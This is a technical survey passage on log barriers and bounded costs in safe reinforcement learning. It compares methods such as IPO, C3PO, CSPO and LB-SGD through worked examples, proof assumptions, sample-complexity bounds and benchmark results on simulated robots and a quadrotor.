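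A barrier used as a potential therefore can't keep an agent away from a wall. With Φ = −B, the log barrier and β = 0.99, an agent that moves from a state where B is 0 to a margin of 0.01, where B is 4.6, loses 4.56 in reward. But it gains 1 per cent of 4.6, or 0.046, for every step it stays there, and the discounted sum of these gains exactly cancels the loss. If the task rewards the agent for staying beside the wall, it will learn to stay there. The exception is an episode that ends at the wall, because the agent then never recovers the loss, unless the designer sets the potential of final states to zero.

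Subtracting wB(h) from the reward at every step works differently, because it penalizes the agent again for each step near the wall. This penalty changes the best policy, as any term meant to constrain an agent must. The barrier terms on HOUND are also of this kind.

The reward r + ḣ + γh is a mixture. With a time step of Δt, ḣ is roughly (h(s′) − h(s))/Δt. That equals a potential-based term with Φ = h/Δt, plus (1 − β)h(s′)/Δt. The potential-based part can only speed up learning. The rest pays the agent about

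p = γ + (1 − β)/Δt

per unit of margin at every step. With γ = 1, β = 0.99 and the Go1's time step of 0.02 seconds, p is 1.5. If training runs to convergence, the savings in energy must come from this steady payment.

A reward bonus of p per unit of margin is a fixed Lagrange multiplier. With p = 1.5, the agent on the interval settles at 0.33 when the reward before the bonus is x, but at 3.3, far outside the interval, when it is 10x.

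Kushwaha and Biron classify barrier terms in the reward as a soft mechanism, meaning that violations can still occur, especially early in exploration and when conditions differ from those in training. They also call the trade-off set by the barrier weight brittle, since a low weight fails to prevent violations and a high one makes the policy too cautious. They describe filters on actions as stricter, but say these usually need a model of the system.

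Their conclusion applies to every finite reward described above. An infinite barrier would in principle be a hard constraint, and they cite a proof by Marvi and Kiumarsi (2021) that a barrier term in a controller's cost preserves safety. But the proof assumes that the barrier's value stays finite, and unbounded noise breaks that assumption. A model-free learner therefore can't rank policies under Gaussian noise using a cost that is infinite at the edge of the safe set.

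### A bounded cost for a quadrotor

Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) chose a bounded cost in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*. They trained a flight policy by working backwards through a simulator to find how each network parameter affects the flight, so the policy's updates follow the cost's slope directly. They wanted the slope to steer the policy away before a collision, without letting a few deep penetrations dominate the update.

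Let s be the clearance in metres between the vehicle and the nearest obstacle, negative inside the obstacle. Apart from some smoothing at the boundary, the cost is exp(−4s) outside and 1 + tanh(−s) inside, so it can never exceed 2. With the smoothing included, it compares with a log barrier as follows:

| Clearance s | Bounded cost | Size of its slope | Size of log barrier's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
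| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0.26 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 2.4 | infinite |
| −0.3 | 1.29 | 0.92 | undefined |
| −0.7 | 1.60 | 0.63 | undefined |

The push is strongest a few centimetres outside the obstacle and weakens toward its centre, where a relaxed barrier's push would keep growing.

The cost enters as a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, not as a fixed deduction. For each flight, Tan and colleagues combine the costs c₁ to c_T of its T steps into one number:

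C = (1/20) ln[(1/T) Σ exp(20cₜ)].

C lies between the average cost and the highest one. Training combines the flights in a batch in a similar way and raises or lowers the multiplier until the result meets a limit of 0.35. This addresses a weakness of limits on total or average cost, such as the one interior-point policy optimisation puts its barrier on, because a brief collision hardly changes the average. For a randomly chosen pair of flights, one with a collision and one without, C is higher for the flight with the collision 99.8 per cent of the time, while the total cost is higher for that flight only 69.7 per cent of the time.

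The limit still doesn't correspond to a single distance. A steady cost of 0.35 means a clearance of 26 centimetres. But in a 300-step flight, C can be as much as ln(300)/20 = 0.285 below the highest cost, so a flight with a single step at a cost of 0.635, where the clearance is 11 centimetres, can also meet the limit.

Tan and colleagues trained the policy among four cylinders of 0.7-metre radius and tested it on 10,240 flights whose direct route was blocked. They compared it with policies with fixed weights on the same constraint; with CGPO, which limits a flight's total cost; and with B2N, an earlier method that adds a fixed collision penalty. The clearance column gives the distance that 95 per cent of flights exceeded at their closest approach.

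| Method | Collisions | Clearance (m) | Goal reached | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2N, trained through the simulator | 0% | 0.665 | 100% | 1.70 |
| B2N, trained with PPO | 0.18% | 0.504 | 90.5% | 3.48 |
| CGPO, limit 5 | 4.12% | 0.042 | 10.3% | 6.40 |
| CGPO, limit 40 | 92.75% | −0.664 | 97.7% | 0.52 |
| Fixed weight 4 | 99.23% | −0.662 | 100% | 0.34 |
| Fixed weight 16 | 8.66% | −0.044 | 67.9% | 6.76 |
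| Fixed weight 32 | 0.29% | 0.081 | 19.4% | 12.05 |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.44% | 0.018 | 100% | 1.17 |

None of the three fixed weights produced a policy that was both safe and useful, which is the brittleness Kushwaha and Biron describe. The adjusted multiplier ended at 2.29, lower than the fixed weight of 4 that led to collisions on almost every flight, so the final weight alone doesn't determine the behaviour. A likely explanation is that the multiplier's starting value of 8 pushed the policy to find routes around the obstacles early on, and that the policy kept to them as the multiplier fell. Flying straight through and flying around are separate local optima, whereas the interval has a single settling point.

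B2N was safer in this test, with no collisions and a much larger clearance. Tan and colleagues emphasise that their policy has a 31 per cent lower task cost, which covers speed tracking and smoothness. But they measure clearance from the vehicle's centre of mass, so the frame of a real quadrotor passing at 1.8 centimetres would hit the obstacle. An operator would have to enlarge each obstacle by at least the vehicle's radius before giving it to the policy.

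With eight obstacles and gaps as narrow as half a metre, their policy reached the goal in 99.0 per cent of 2,112 flights and B2N in 58.3 per cent. A policy can reach the goal without avoiding the obstacles, as the fixed weight of 4 shows. In the worst 5 per cent of flights, their policy went at least 19 centimetres into an obstacle, and B2N at least 38.

To test the bounded cost, Tan and colleagues replaced it with B2N's cost, which rises linearly inside an obstacle, and set the limit to match the same clearance. The multiplier then kept growing throughout training, whereas it settled with the bounded cost. The multiplier changes in proportion to the violation, so deep penetrations raised it a lot. It hardly fell on safe flights, because B2N's cost is close to zero outside obstacles and the matching limit was also close to zero. The two costs differ both inside and outside obstacles, so the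 test doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the bound. It also didn't include a cost that goes to infinity.

They also proved that the policy repeatedly meets the limit during training, to any chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that the constraint's slope is never zero near or beyond the limit, and it doesn't show that the policy stays within the limit between those times.

The policy then flew without further training in a more detailed simulator, where the deepest penetration in 100 flights was 9.7 centimetres. On a real quadrotor tracked by cameras in the room, it flew a 12-leg circuit around four cylinders. It reached every goal but cut 8 centimetres into a cylinder on one leg.

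## Interior-point Policy Optimization: a barrier on average cost

A barrier on each state fails under Gaussian exploration, because any chance of leaving the safe set makes the average barrier cost infinite. A learner can avoid this by averaging an ordinary, finite cost and then applying the barrier to the average. The result is finite for every policy whose average cost is below the limit.

In the interval example with exploration noise, suppose each step outside the interval costs 1 and the limit on the average cost is 0.35. The agent that aims for 0.9 has an average cost of 0.31, which leaves a margin of 0.04 and gives a log barrier cost of 3.2. The more cautious agent, which aims for the centre, now ranks first because it has a margin of almost 0.35 and a barrier cost of only 1.05.

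In *IPO*, Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) turned this idea into a training method called interior-point policy optimisation (IPO). It builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far one batch of data can change the policy. PPO's clipped objective multiplies each action's advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. The advantage is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. Once a good action's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, often 20 per cent, a further rise adds nothing to the objective.

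One round of IPO has five steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the advantages and the average cost C.
3. Compute the margin h = d − C, where d is the limit.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to raise the clipped objective plus w ln h.
5. Collect a new batch with the new policy and repeat.

The cost can be a discounted total per episode or a mean per time step. Each additional constraint adds its own logarithm. IPO keeps w fixed during training, unlike an interior-point solver, which lowers it in stages.

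### The implied multiplier

As in the interval example, the log barrier acts as a Lagrange multiplier of size w/h. In IPO this multiplier is

λ = w/(d − C).

With a limit of 1, IPO's multiplier is w at zero cost, 5w at a cost of 0.8 and 100w at 0.99. It depends only on the current margin, so it rises before a violation and falls as soon as the margin grows. An ordinary Lagrangian method raises its multiplier only after the policy breaks the limit, and the multiplier can stay high long after the policy is safe again.

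OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, implements IPO without evaluating a logarithm. It divides w by the measured margin to get a multiplier, then subtracts the multiplier times each action's cost advantage from that action's reward advantage. It divides the result by one plus the multiplier so that a large multiplier doesn't produce a huge update.

### Where the proof needs convexity

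Liu and colleagues state that IPO's objective falls short of the best allowed value by at most the number of constraints times w. Their proof follows the one for convex problems. They assume without proof that a policy where the barrier objective has zero slope also maximises the Lagrangian, which is the reward plus the sum of each constraint's margin times its multiplier w/h.

A neural network's objective isn't convex, so that step can fail. Suppose the barrier objective has two peaks, with w = 0.1 and one constraint:

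| Policy | Reward | Margin | Reward + w ln h | Reward + λh, with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.001 | −0.19 | 0.5001 |

Policy A is the best policy under the barrier objective, and the slope there is zero. The multiplier at A is 0.1/1 = 0.1, but with that multiplier the Lagrangian is higher at B than at A. Policy A falls short of B by 0.5, five times the 0.1 that the bound allows. The bound can therefore fail even when training finds the best policy under the barrier objective.

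If the agent could toss a weighted coin before each episode to choose between A and B, the bound would hold again. The barrier objective is highest when the agent picks B 80 per cent of the time, which gives an average reward of 0.4005 and a shortfall of 0.0995. Allowing such mixtures fills in the gap between the two peaks and makes the problem convex. But averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour, so gradient training can't generally reach these mixtures.

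Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, recovered a version of the bound without assuming convexity in the parameters. For m constraints they proved that

shortfall ≤ mw + E(1 + Σ w/hᵢ) + K × (size of the remaining slope).

E measures how poorly the policy class can represent the advantages, and the implied multipliers w/hᵢ magnify it. K grows as the policy becomes less random. The proof assumes that the policy always keeps some randomness, but the usual networks for discrete actions violate this assumption as they approach a deterministic policy.

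The error term can easily exceed mw. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. A mean squared error of 0.0001 in representing the advantages then gives E = 1, which is ten times mw when m = 1 and w = 0.1.

Liu and colleagues' theorem also concerns the clipped objective, which approximates the true return only near the policy that collected the data. Even where the bound holds, it limits the loss in a single update, not the loss in the final policy's return.

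### Four tasks and a loose limit

Liu and colleagues tested IPO on four simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each:

- Point-Gather: an agent collects two apples and should avoid eight bombs.
- Point-Circle: an agent earns reward for running around a circle but should stay inside a smaller safe region.
- HalfCheetah-Safe: a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit.
- Mars-Rover: a rover crosses a grid with holes, and the constraint limits its probability of falling into one.

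The IPO paper compares IPO with two earlier methods. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) approximates the reward and the cost near the current policy and looks for the best small step that keeps the predicted cost within the limit. Primal-dual optimisation (PDO) adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training. In the comparison, PDO used the same clipped objective as IPO.

With limits on discounted total cost, IPO ended with more reward and less cost than CPO on the first three tasks, although CPO converged faster. PDO matched IPO's final policy on Point-Gather but varied more during training, and PDO did worst on Point-Circle and earned the least reward on HalfCheetah-Safe. With limits on mean cost, which CPO doesn't support, IPO met the limit on Point-Gather, Point-Circle and Mars-Rover, while PDO sometimes ended above the limit. IPO also met two limits at once when Liu and colleagues added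 a second kind of bomb.

The comparison with PDO is the weaker one, because Liu and colleagues attribute PDO's result on Point-Circle to a bad starting multiplier and learning rate, even though they searched for good values of both. IPO requires tuning only w. A smaller w brings more reward and more cost but slower convergence, so a binary search can find a suitable value. They usually start with w equal to one divided by the largest return. This starting value is smaller when rewards are larger, but a steeper reward needs a larger w to keep the same margin, so the search still has to correct it.

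The most informative experiment raised Point-Gather's limit from 0.1 bombs per episode to 1. An untrained policy already met this limit, averaging about 0.8 bombs. During training, CPO's average rose to about 1 and IPO's fell to about 0.25. Each method earned almost the same reward as the unconstrained algorithm it builds on.

The barrier's slope explains why IPO's cost kept falling. At an average of 0.8 bombs the multiplier was 5w, which gave the agent a strong incentive to avoid them. At 0.25 it was 1.33w, and even at zero it would have been w. CPO doesn't penalize bombs while the predicted average is within the limit. Liu and colleagues describe CPO as pushing its cost up to the limit, but a simpler explanation is that the agent hit more bombs as it learned to chase apples, and nothing held the average down until it reached 1.

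IPO gave up almost no reward here by keeping a margin below the cost limit, because hitting bombs doesn't help the agent collect apples. It gives up more when reward and cost rise together, as they do for a robot that earns reward for speed. Suppose each unit of average cost brings r units of reward, the limit on average cost is 25, and w = 10. The policy stops w/r below the limit and gives up r × w/r = w = 10 units of reward. If r = 1, it stops at a cost of 15 and loses 40 per cent of the 25 units available. If r = 10, it stops at 24 and loses 4 per cent of 250. The loss is serious when w is large compared with the reward that the allowed cost can bring.

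### Averages, samples and unsafe starts

A limit on the average doesn't limit the worst episode. Ignoring discounting, a policy that hits one bomb in 8 per cent of episodes averages 0.08, and so does one that hits all eight bombs in 1 per cent of episodes. Under a limit of 0.1, both have a margin of 0.02 and the same barrier cost. A designer who cares more about the eight-bomb episodes has to make an episode's cost rise more than proportionally with the number of bombs hit.

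The learner also has to estimate the average from a batch of episodes, and a small margin magnifies the error. For the policy that hits one bomb in 8 per cent of episodes, the correct multiplier is w/0.02 = 50w. A batch of 100 episodes with five bombs gives 20w, and one with nine gives 100w. About 28 per cent of such batches contain ten or more bombs, which makes the estimated margin zero or negative and the logarithm undefined, even though the policy is safe. In Ni and Kamgarpour's analysis, the number of episodes needed to estimate the slope accurately grows as one over the fourth power of the margin, so halving the margin requires sixteen times as many episodes.

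If the policy starts outside the safe set, the logarithm is undefined from the first update. This is the case in Liu and colleagues' main experiment on Point-Gather, where the limit was 0.1 and an untrained policy hits about 0.8 bombs. The margin is then −0.7, and the multiplier formula gives −1.4w, which would reward the agent for hitting bombs. Their published algorithm has no step for this case, so their program presumably handled it another way. OmniSafe replaces a negative multiplier with a fixed maximum, and later methods for recovering from an unsafe start change the barrier.

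An update can push the policy over the cost limit even from a safe start, because PPO's clipping restricts changes in action probabilities, not average cost. Ni and Kamgarpour found that IPO stayed safe throughout training in a grid-world only after they tuned its step size by hand.

### A limit that recedes

A fixed w keeps the policy below the cost limit even when the best policy lies on it. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, remove this bias without a schedule for w. Their method, C3PO, limits how much of the remaining margin below the limit each update may use.

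The rule comes from an earlier method of theirs, C-TRPO, which measures the size of an update partly with a barrier. If an update uses up a fraction u of the margin, the barrier part of its size is

−ln(1 − u) − u.

This is zero for u = 0 and infinite for u = 1, where the new policy would reach the limit. Because it depends only on u, capping it is the same as capping the fraction of the margin that an update may use. A cap of 0.0013, for example, allows 5 per cent. C3PO applies the 5 per cent rule directly, by maximising

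reward advantage − κ × max(0, predicted rise in cost − 0.05h).

The factor κ, which was 30 in the experiments, sets the strength of the penalty. As long as the penalty is effective and the predictions are accurate, the margin satisfies h(next) ≥ 0.95h(now), so each update can shrink it by at most 5%. This is the condition that a discrete-time control barrier function puts on successive states, applied here to successive policies. It lets the policy get as close to the limit as the reward warrants, but only gradually. A policy that starts with a cost of 5 under a limit of 25 has a margin of 20. If every update shrinks the margin by the full 5%, it halves after about 14 updates and falls to 0.2 after 90.

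Milosevic and colleagues argue that a policy that reaches the cost limit early may get stuck at a poor local optimum. They support this with selected training curves in which Lagrangian methods oscillated around the limit and ended with less reward.

C3PO's penalty is finite and also works outside the safe set. If h is negative, the penalty applies unless the update is predicted to bring the cost back to the limit. But a finite penalty enforces the limit only if κ exceeds the true Lagrange multiplier, and the proof that this is enough again assumes convexity. In tests on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, C3PO met the limit on six. It exceeded the limit on PointGoal and CarButton, where a robot must reach targets while avoiding hazards, with average costs of 37.9 and 53.4.

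### IPO against newer methods

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, used IPO as one of eleven baselines for a new Lagrangian method. CSPO adds a correction to the usual multiplier λ when the average cost exceeds the limit by an amount g:

effective multiplier = λ + αg/s².

Here s is the steepness of the cost with respect to the network's parameters, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the excess to remove. The shortest step back to the limit has length g/s. If g = 5, this length is 2.5 when s = 2 and 0.5 when s = 10. CSPO therefore takes a smaller corrective step where the cost is steep, because a large step there would overshoot.

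The correction is zero inside the safe set, so it introduces no bias there, but it gives no signal that the policy is nearing the limit. CSPO still broke the limit repeatedly during training. On PointGoal it took 3.1 training epochs on average to become safe again, compared with 7.1 for PPO with an ordinary multiplier.

The table shows final reward and cost. The C3PO results come from Milosevic and colleagues' study, which used the same cost limit (25), number of training steps and number of seeds (five) as Belouadah and colleagues' study. Both studies tested C-TRPO, and its rewards in the two differed by at most about 6 per cent on five of the six shared tasks, so a rough comparison is reasonable.

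| Task | IPO reward | IPO cost | CSPO reward | CSPO cost | C3PO reward | C3PO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,124 | 26.6 | 3,232 | 24.5 | 3,043 | 15.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,826 | 23.8 | 2,008 | 15.5 | 2,458 | 13.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,270 | 30.4 | 6,497 | 18.0 | 5,389 | 1.2 |
| Hopper | 186 | 27.1 | 1,692 | 7.1 | 1,674 | 9.9 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 25.6 | 91 | 4.8 | – | – |
| CarButton | 1.1 | 34.7 | 0.7 | 23.4 | 2.3 | 53.4 |
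| CarGoal | 27.4 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 24.0 | – | – |
| PointButton | 7.9 | 28.6 | 10.2 | 24.4 | – | – |
| PointGoal | 23.4 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 37.9 |

IPO met the limit only on HalfCheetah, while CSPO met it on all nine tasks. IPO earned more reward than CSPO only on CarButton and CarGoal, where it exceeded the limit. On Hopper, IPO exceeded the limit even though it earned only about a ninth as much reward as CSPO.

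An infinite barrier can't produce average costs above the limit, because it is undefined there. Belouadah and colleagues ran the baselines in OmniSafe, whose version of IPO caps the multiplier. With w = 10 and a cap of 2, for example, the multiplier would stop rising at an average cost of 20 and stay at 2 even if the cost passed the limit of 25. A policy that gained more than 2 units of reward per extra unit of cost would then keep increasing its cost.

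The cap is probably not the only cause of IPO's deficit. Belouadah and colleagues list a single penalty factor of 10 for IPO on tasks whose rewards range from about 1 to more than 6,000, whereas Liu and colleagues chose w separately for each task. For their own method, Belouadah and colleagues used one value of α for the running tasks and another for navigation. Tuning may therefore explain some of the deficit, but the study doesn't separate its effect from those of the cap and noisy cost estimates.

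## Log-barrier gradient descent that stays safe while learning

Tuning IPO's step size by hand, as Ni and Kamgarpour did in their grid-world, would be dangerous on a real machine, because you usually find out that a step is too long when it breaks the limit. Before each step, a safer learner has to use its own measurements to work out how far it can safely move.

Gradient descent can step over an infinite barrier because it computes the slope only at the points where it lands. In the interval example with reward x and w = 0.01, suppose a learner starts at the centre and moves by 0.1 times the slope each time. On its tenth step it reaches 0.979. The barrier's slope there cancels only about half of the reward's, so the eleventh step takes the learner to 1.03, past the edge at x = 1.

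### Curvature and step size

The largest usable step size depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Near the settling point, a step size of s multiplies the remaining error by 1 − s × curvature. If s × curvature is above 2, the error grows at every step, so the learner never settles. The weighted log barrier has curvature 2w(1 + x²)/(1 − x²)². At the settling point 1 − x² equals 2wx, so the curvature there is (1 + x²)/(2wx²).

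| Barrier weight w | Settling point | Curvature there | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 3.4 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 101 | 0.020 |

For small weights, the curvature is about 1/w and the largest stable step size is about 2w. In one variable, the shorter step barely slows convergence, because the steeper change in slope compensates for it. With many parameters, the same short step also applies to directions along the wall, where the barrier adds little curvature, so progress in those directions slows in proportion to w.

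Interior-point solvers avoid the slowdown with Newton's method, which adjusts the step to the curvature in each direction. A learner with hundreds of thousands of parameters and only noisy measurements of its constraints can't easily do that. *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) reports that researchers used to think plain gradient methods might need exponentially many steps on a barrier. Hinder and Ye then showed that a polynomial number is enough if the step size adapts to the margin. A fixed step size is unsafe even if it is stable at the settling point, because it can carry a learner that is much closer to the wall past the opposite side of the safe set, as it did with the physical state in feedback control.

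### How LB-SGD chooses its steps

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built an adaptive step into a method called LB-SGD. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, which follows noisy estimates of the slope. The learner knows neither the reward function nor the constraints, and can only measure them at the points it tries. It proceeds as follows:

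1. Start from a point known to be safe, with some margin to spare on every constraint.
2. Measure the reward, the margins and their slopes several times at the current point, and average the results.
3. Compute the slope of the barrier objective by adding w × (slope of the margin)/(margin) for each constraint to the slope of the reward.
4. Subtract an allowance for noise from each measured margin to get a cautious lower estimate, and add one to each measured slope.
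5. Use these cautious figures to calculate a safe step size, take the step, and return to step 2.

The step size has two caps. One limits how far the learner moves, so that no margin can shrink by more than half in a single step. For a constraint with margin h, the longest allowed move is

h/(2|g| + √(hM)),

where g is the slope of the margin in the direction of travel and M is a known upper bound on the margin's curvature. In the interval, g has size 2x and M is 2:

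| Position x | Margin h | Longest allowed move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.0048 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.00049 |

The other cap is one divided by an upper estimate of the barrier objective's curvature near the current point. With exact measurements, this gives a step size of 0.011 at the settling point for w = 0.1 and 0.0012 for w = 0.01, both about a sixteenth of the largest stable step. At x = 0.999 with w = 0.1, a fixed step size of 0.03 moved the agent about 3 units, while LB-SGD moves it 0.00012 toward the centre. The agent then takes dozens of steps to return to the settling point, but it never leaves the interval.

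When a machine provides only values and not gradients, LB-SGD estimates the gradients by measuring at random points on a small sphere around the current point. Usmanova and colleagues keep the sphere small enough that every point on it is safe. They avoid Gaussian perturbations because these can land arbitrarily far away.

### The guarantee and its conditions

LB-SGD keeps every point it measures during a run safe, with a probability the designer chooses. The proof adds up the chances that each estimate is wrong by more than its allowance. With one constraint and 10,000 steps, there are 30,000 such estimates. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, each estimate can have at most a one in three million chance of failing, which requires an allowance of about 3.9 times the noise in the averaged measurement. A single estimate at 1 per cent risk would need 2.1 times the noise, so the long run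 less than doubles the allowance. If a single measurement of the margin has noise of 0.05, the average of 100 measurements has noise of 0.005, and a measured margin of 0.05 counts as 0.031 after the allowance is subtracted.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The safe set has a finite width, and the learner starts strictly inside it.
- The designer knows upper bounds on the slopes and curvatures of the reward and the margins.
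- The noise has no heavier tails than a Gaussian, the designer knows its size, and any bias in the measured slopes is small.
- Near the boundary there is always a direction that leads away from every nearby wall at once, at no less than some minimum rate.

A convex safe set with an interior always satisfies the last condition. A narrow corridor can violate it, because moving away from one wall means moving toward the other. Ni and Kamgarpour give an example without this condition in which the learner can come within roughly exp(−1/w) of the boundary. That distance is about 0.00005 for w = 0.1 and an unmeasurably small 10⁻⁴³ for w = 0.01.

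When the conditions hold, every margin stays above cw throughout the run, for some constant c. The proven value of c falls quickly as constraints are added. In the most favourable geometry, it is 0.04 for one constraint, 0.00125 for two and 0.000000003 for five. These are worst-case values, but the number of measurements the proof requires depends on them.

A safe starting point can also be hard to find. *A Safe Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need one but allows some constraint violations during learning.

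### How many measurements safety takes

As with IPO, the number of measurements needed for an accurate slope grows as one over the fourth power of the margin, because the noise in the measured margin has to shrink with the margin's square. LB-SGD comes within a distance proportional to w of the boundary, and w has to be about as small as the accuracy ε the designer wants. For convex and non-convex problems, each step therefore takes about 1/ε⁴ measurements. The totals, up to constants and logarithms, are:

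| Problem | Result | Steps | Measurements in total | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | reward within ε of the best | 1/ε | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times as many |
| Convex | reward within ε of the best | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times as many |
| Non-convex | a nearly flat point of the barrier objective | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁷ | 128 times as many |

"Strongly convex" means the barrier objective curves by at least a fixed amount in every direction. If the learner measures only values, the totals also grow with the square of the number of parameters.

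Usmanova and colleagues compare these totals with results for methods that know the constraints in advance. For convex problems measured by value, the best practical method they cite needs a number of measurements proportional to 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε⁶. At an accuracy of 0.1, staying safe under unknown constraints therefore takes about a thousand times as many measurements. The gap is the same size for non-convex problems, where even learners with no constraints need at least 1/ε⁴. But nobody had proved how many measurements a safe learner must take, so part of the gap could come from the method or its analysis.

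### Tests against safe Bayesian optimisation

The main alternative is safe Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the measurements and tries only points that the model predicts are safe. SafeOpt, the standard version, can find the global optimum, whereas LB-SGD may stop at a local one. But the number of measurements SafeOpt needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A variant called LineBO searches along one line at a time to reduce that number.

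Usmanova and colleagues ran three comparisons, averaged over ten runs each. The optimum was on the boundary in all of them.

| Test problem | Variables | SafeOpt | LineBO | LB-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, linear constraints | 2 | 4.3 s | 8.2 s | 0.4 s |
| Quadratic, linear constraints | 4 | 213 s | 41 s | 0.8 s |
| Rosenbrock function (non-convex) | 4 | 63 s | 13 s | 0.3 s |
| Inverted bell curve | 2 | – | 13 s | 0.8 s |
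| Inverted bell curve | 20 | – | 1,038 s | 2.7 s |

The times cover computation only. LB-SGD also needed fewer measurements than SafeOpt and LineBO on the quadratic problem with four variables. On the Rosenbrock function, it beat SafeOpt and roughly matched LineBO. On the bell curve with 10 and 20 variables, LineBO tended to get stuck at the boundary, where few of its random lines offer a safe improvement. When Usmanova and colleagues widened the safe set so that the optimum was well inside it, LineBO became efficient again and neither method broke a constraint.

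These tests were easier than the theory assumes. In the quadratic problem the noise was only 0.001, so one or two measurements per step were enough. The program also raised any measured margin below a small positive number to that number, which limits the barrier's slope, as OmniSafe's cap on IPO's multiplier does.

A further test used a neural policy with about 588,400 parameters in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot has to reach a goal and avoid obstacles using camera images. The constraint was a limit on expected total cost, so the barrier surrounded a set of policies, as in IPO. To start from a safe policy, Usmanova and colleagues first trained with a large goal area and then switched to a smaller one, using three robots and five random seeds for each. After the switch, LB-SGD kept the cost within its limit, while an augmented Lagrangian method had to find its multiplier again and failed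 to stay safe. LB-SGD's final policies earned slightly less reward because the robot explored less.

### Safety at every policy update

For general non-convex problems, LB-SGD is guaranteed only to reach a nearly flat point, which could be far from the best policy. For constrained Markov decision processes, Ni and Kamgarpour proved that the policy is safe at every update with high probability, and that the last policy is close to the best one, apart from the representation error in the bound they used to repair IPO's theory. The learner needs only ordinary episodes, not a simulator that can restart from any state. The total number of samples grows as 1/ε⁶.

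The same bound implies that a point where the gradient is close to zero can't be a poor solution. LB-SGD adds step-size control, which keeps the margins in the bound from shrinking to zero.

The closest earlier method without a simulator needs about 1/ε⁴ samples, so at an accuracy of 0.1, keeping every update safe takes about a hundred times as many samples. The earlier method guarantees only that the average violation over all of training is zero. A policy that breaks the limit badly can therefore be offset by others that were more cautious than necessary, but if it ran on a real machine, it could still have caused damage.

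The proven total is much larger than the powers of ε alone would indicate, because it includes a factor of 1/(1 − β)²² for one constraint, where β is the discount factor. With β = 0.9 this factor is 10²², and each further constraint multiplies it by 10¹², so the bound is too large to help a designer plan training.

In practice the method needs far fewer episodes, though still many. Ni and Kamgarpour tested it on a 6 × 6 grid with two limits on time spent in forbidden cells. LB-SGD used 3,000 episodes per update, or 12 million over 4,000 updates. The hand-tuned version of IPO, with the same number of episodes per update, converged faster and got closer to the best reward because LB-SGD's steps are more cautious. Ni and Kamgarpour also note that any of the methods they tested may occasionally take a bad step and leave the safe set. When that happens, their program goes back to an earlier policy,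 collects more episodes and tries a shorter step.

### Large neural policies

A large neural policy is unlikely to meet the conditions of the proof. Ni and Kamgarpour measure the required randomness with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each combination of parameters affects the action probabilities. Its smallest non-zero eigenvalue must stay above a fixed positive number. A softmax policy turns scores into probabilities, and if it has one state and two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, this eigenvalue is 2p(1 − p). It is 0.5 when the actions are equally likely, about 0.02 at p = 0.99 and about 0.002 at p = 0.999. The number of samples needed grows as one over the eigenvalue, so the guarantee has no practical value for a policy that becomes nearly certain of its actions.

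The designer can restrict the parameters so that the policy never becomes nearly certain, but this may reduce its reward. Gaussian policies for continuous actions avoid this failure, but a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters tends to have many parameter combinations that hardly affect its actions, and these make the smallest eigenvalue tiny.

Setting the step size also requires a true upper bound on curvature, which the designer can calculate for a table of softmax scores. For a network, Ni and Kamgarpour suggest estimating the bound from sampled episodes, but if the estimate is too low, the steps can be too long and the safety proof no longer holds.

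Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their Safety Gym test broke some of the assumptions. The learner estimated rewards and costs with a learned model of the environment, so its measurements were biased and the noise had no guaranteed form. They regard the condition on directions near the boundary as satisfied because there was only one constraint. Even then, the condition requires the cost to have a definite slope everywhere near the limit, which a neural network doesn't guarantee. The test is good evidence that the method can work on a large policy, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

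### Later work

A limit on expected cost still allows single episodes to go badly. Ni and Kamgarpour (2024), in *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint*, put the barrier on the probability that an episode succeeds, meaning that the system reaches its target in time without leaving the safe set. They add a flag to the state that records whether the episode has failed, is still safe or has succeeded, and they apply the constraint to the final flag. They prove that the log-barrier method keeps the success probability above its limit during learning.

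This constraint has an unwelcome side effect. In one example, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least 0.4, and chance decides whether it passes through an unsafe state on its way. If it has stayed safe, the best policy heads for the target 80 per cent of the time. Once it has passed through the unsafe state, the episode can no longer count as a success, so the best policy ignores the target and always takes the reward. A designer who cares how long the system stays outside the safe set would need a further constraint.

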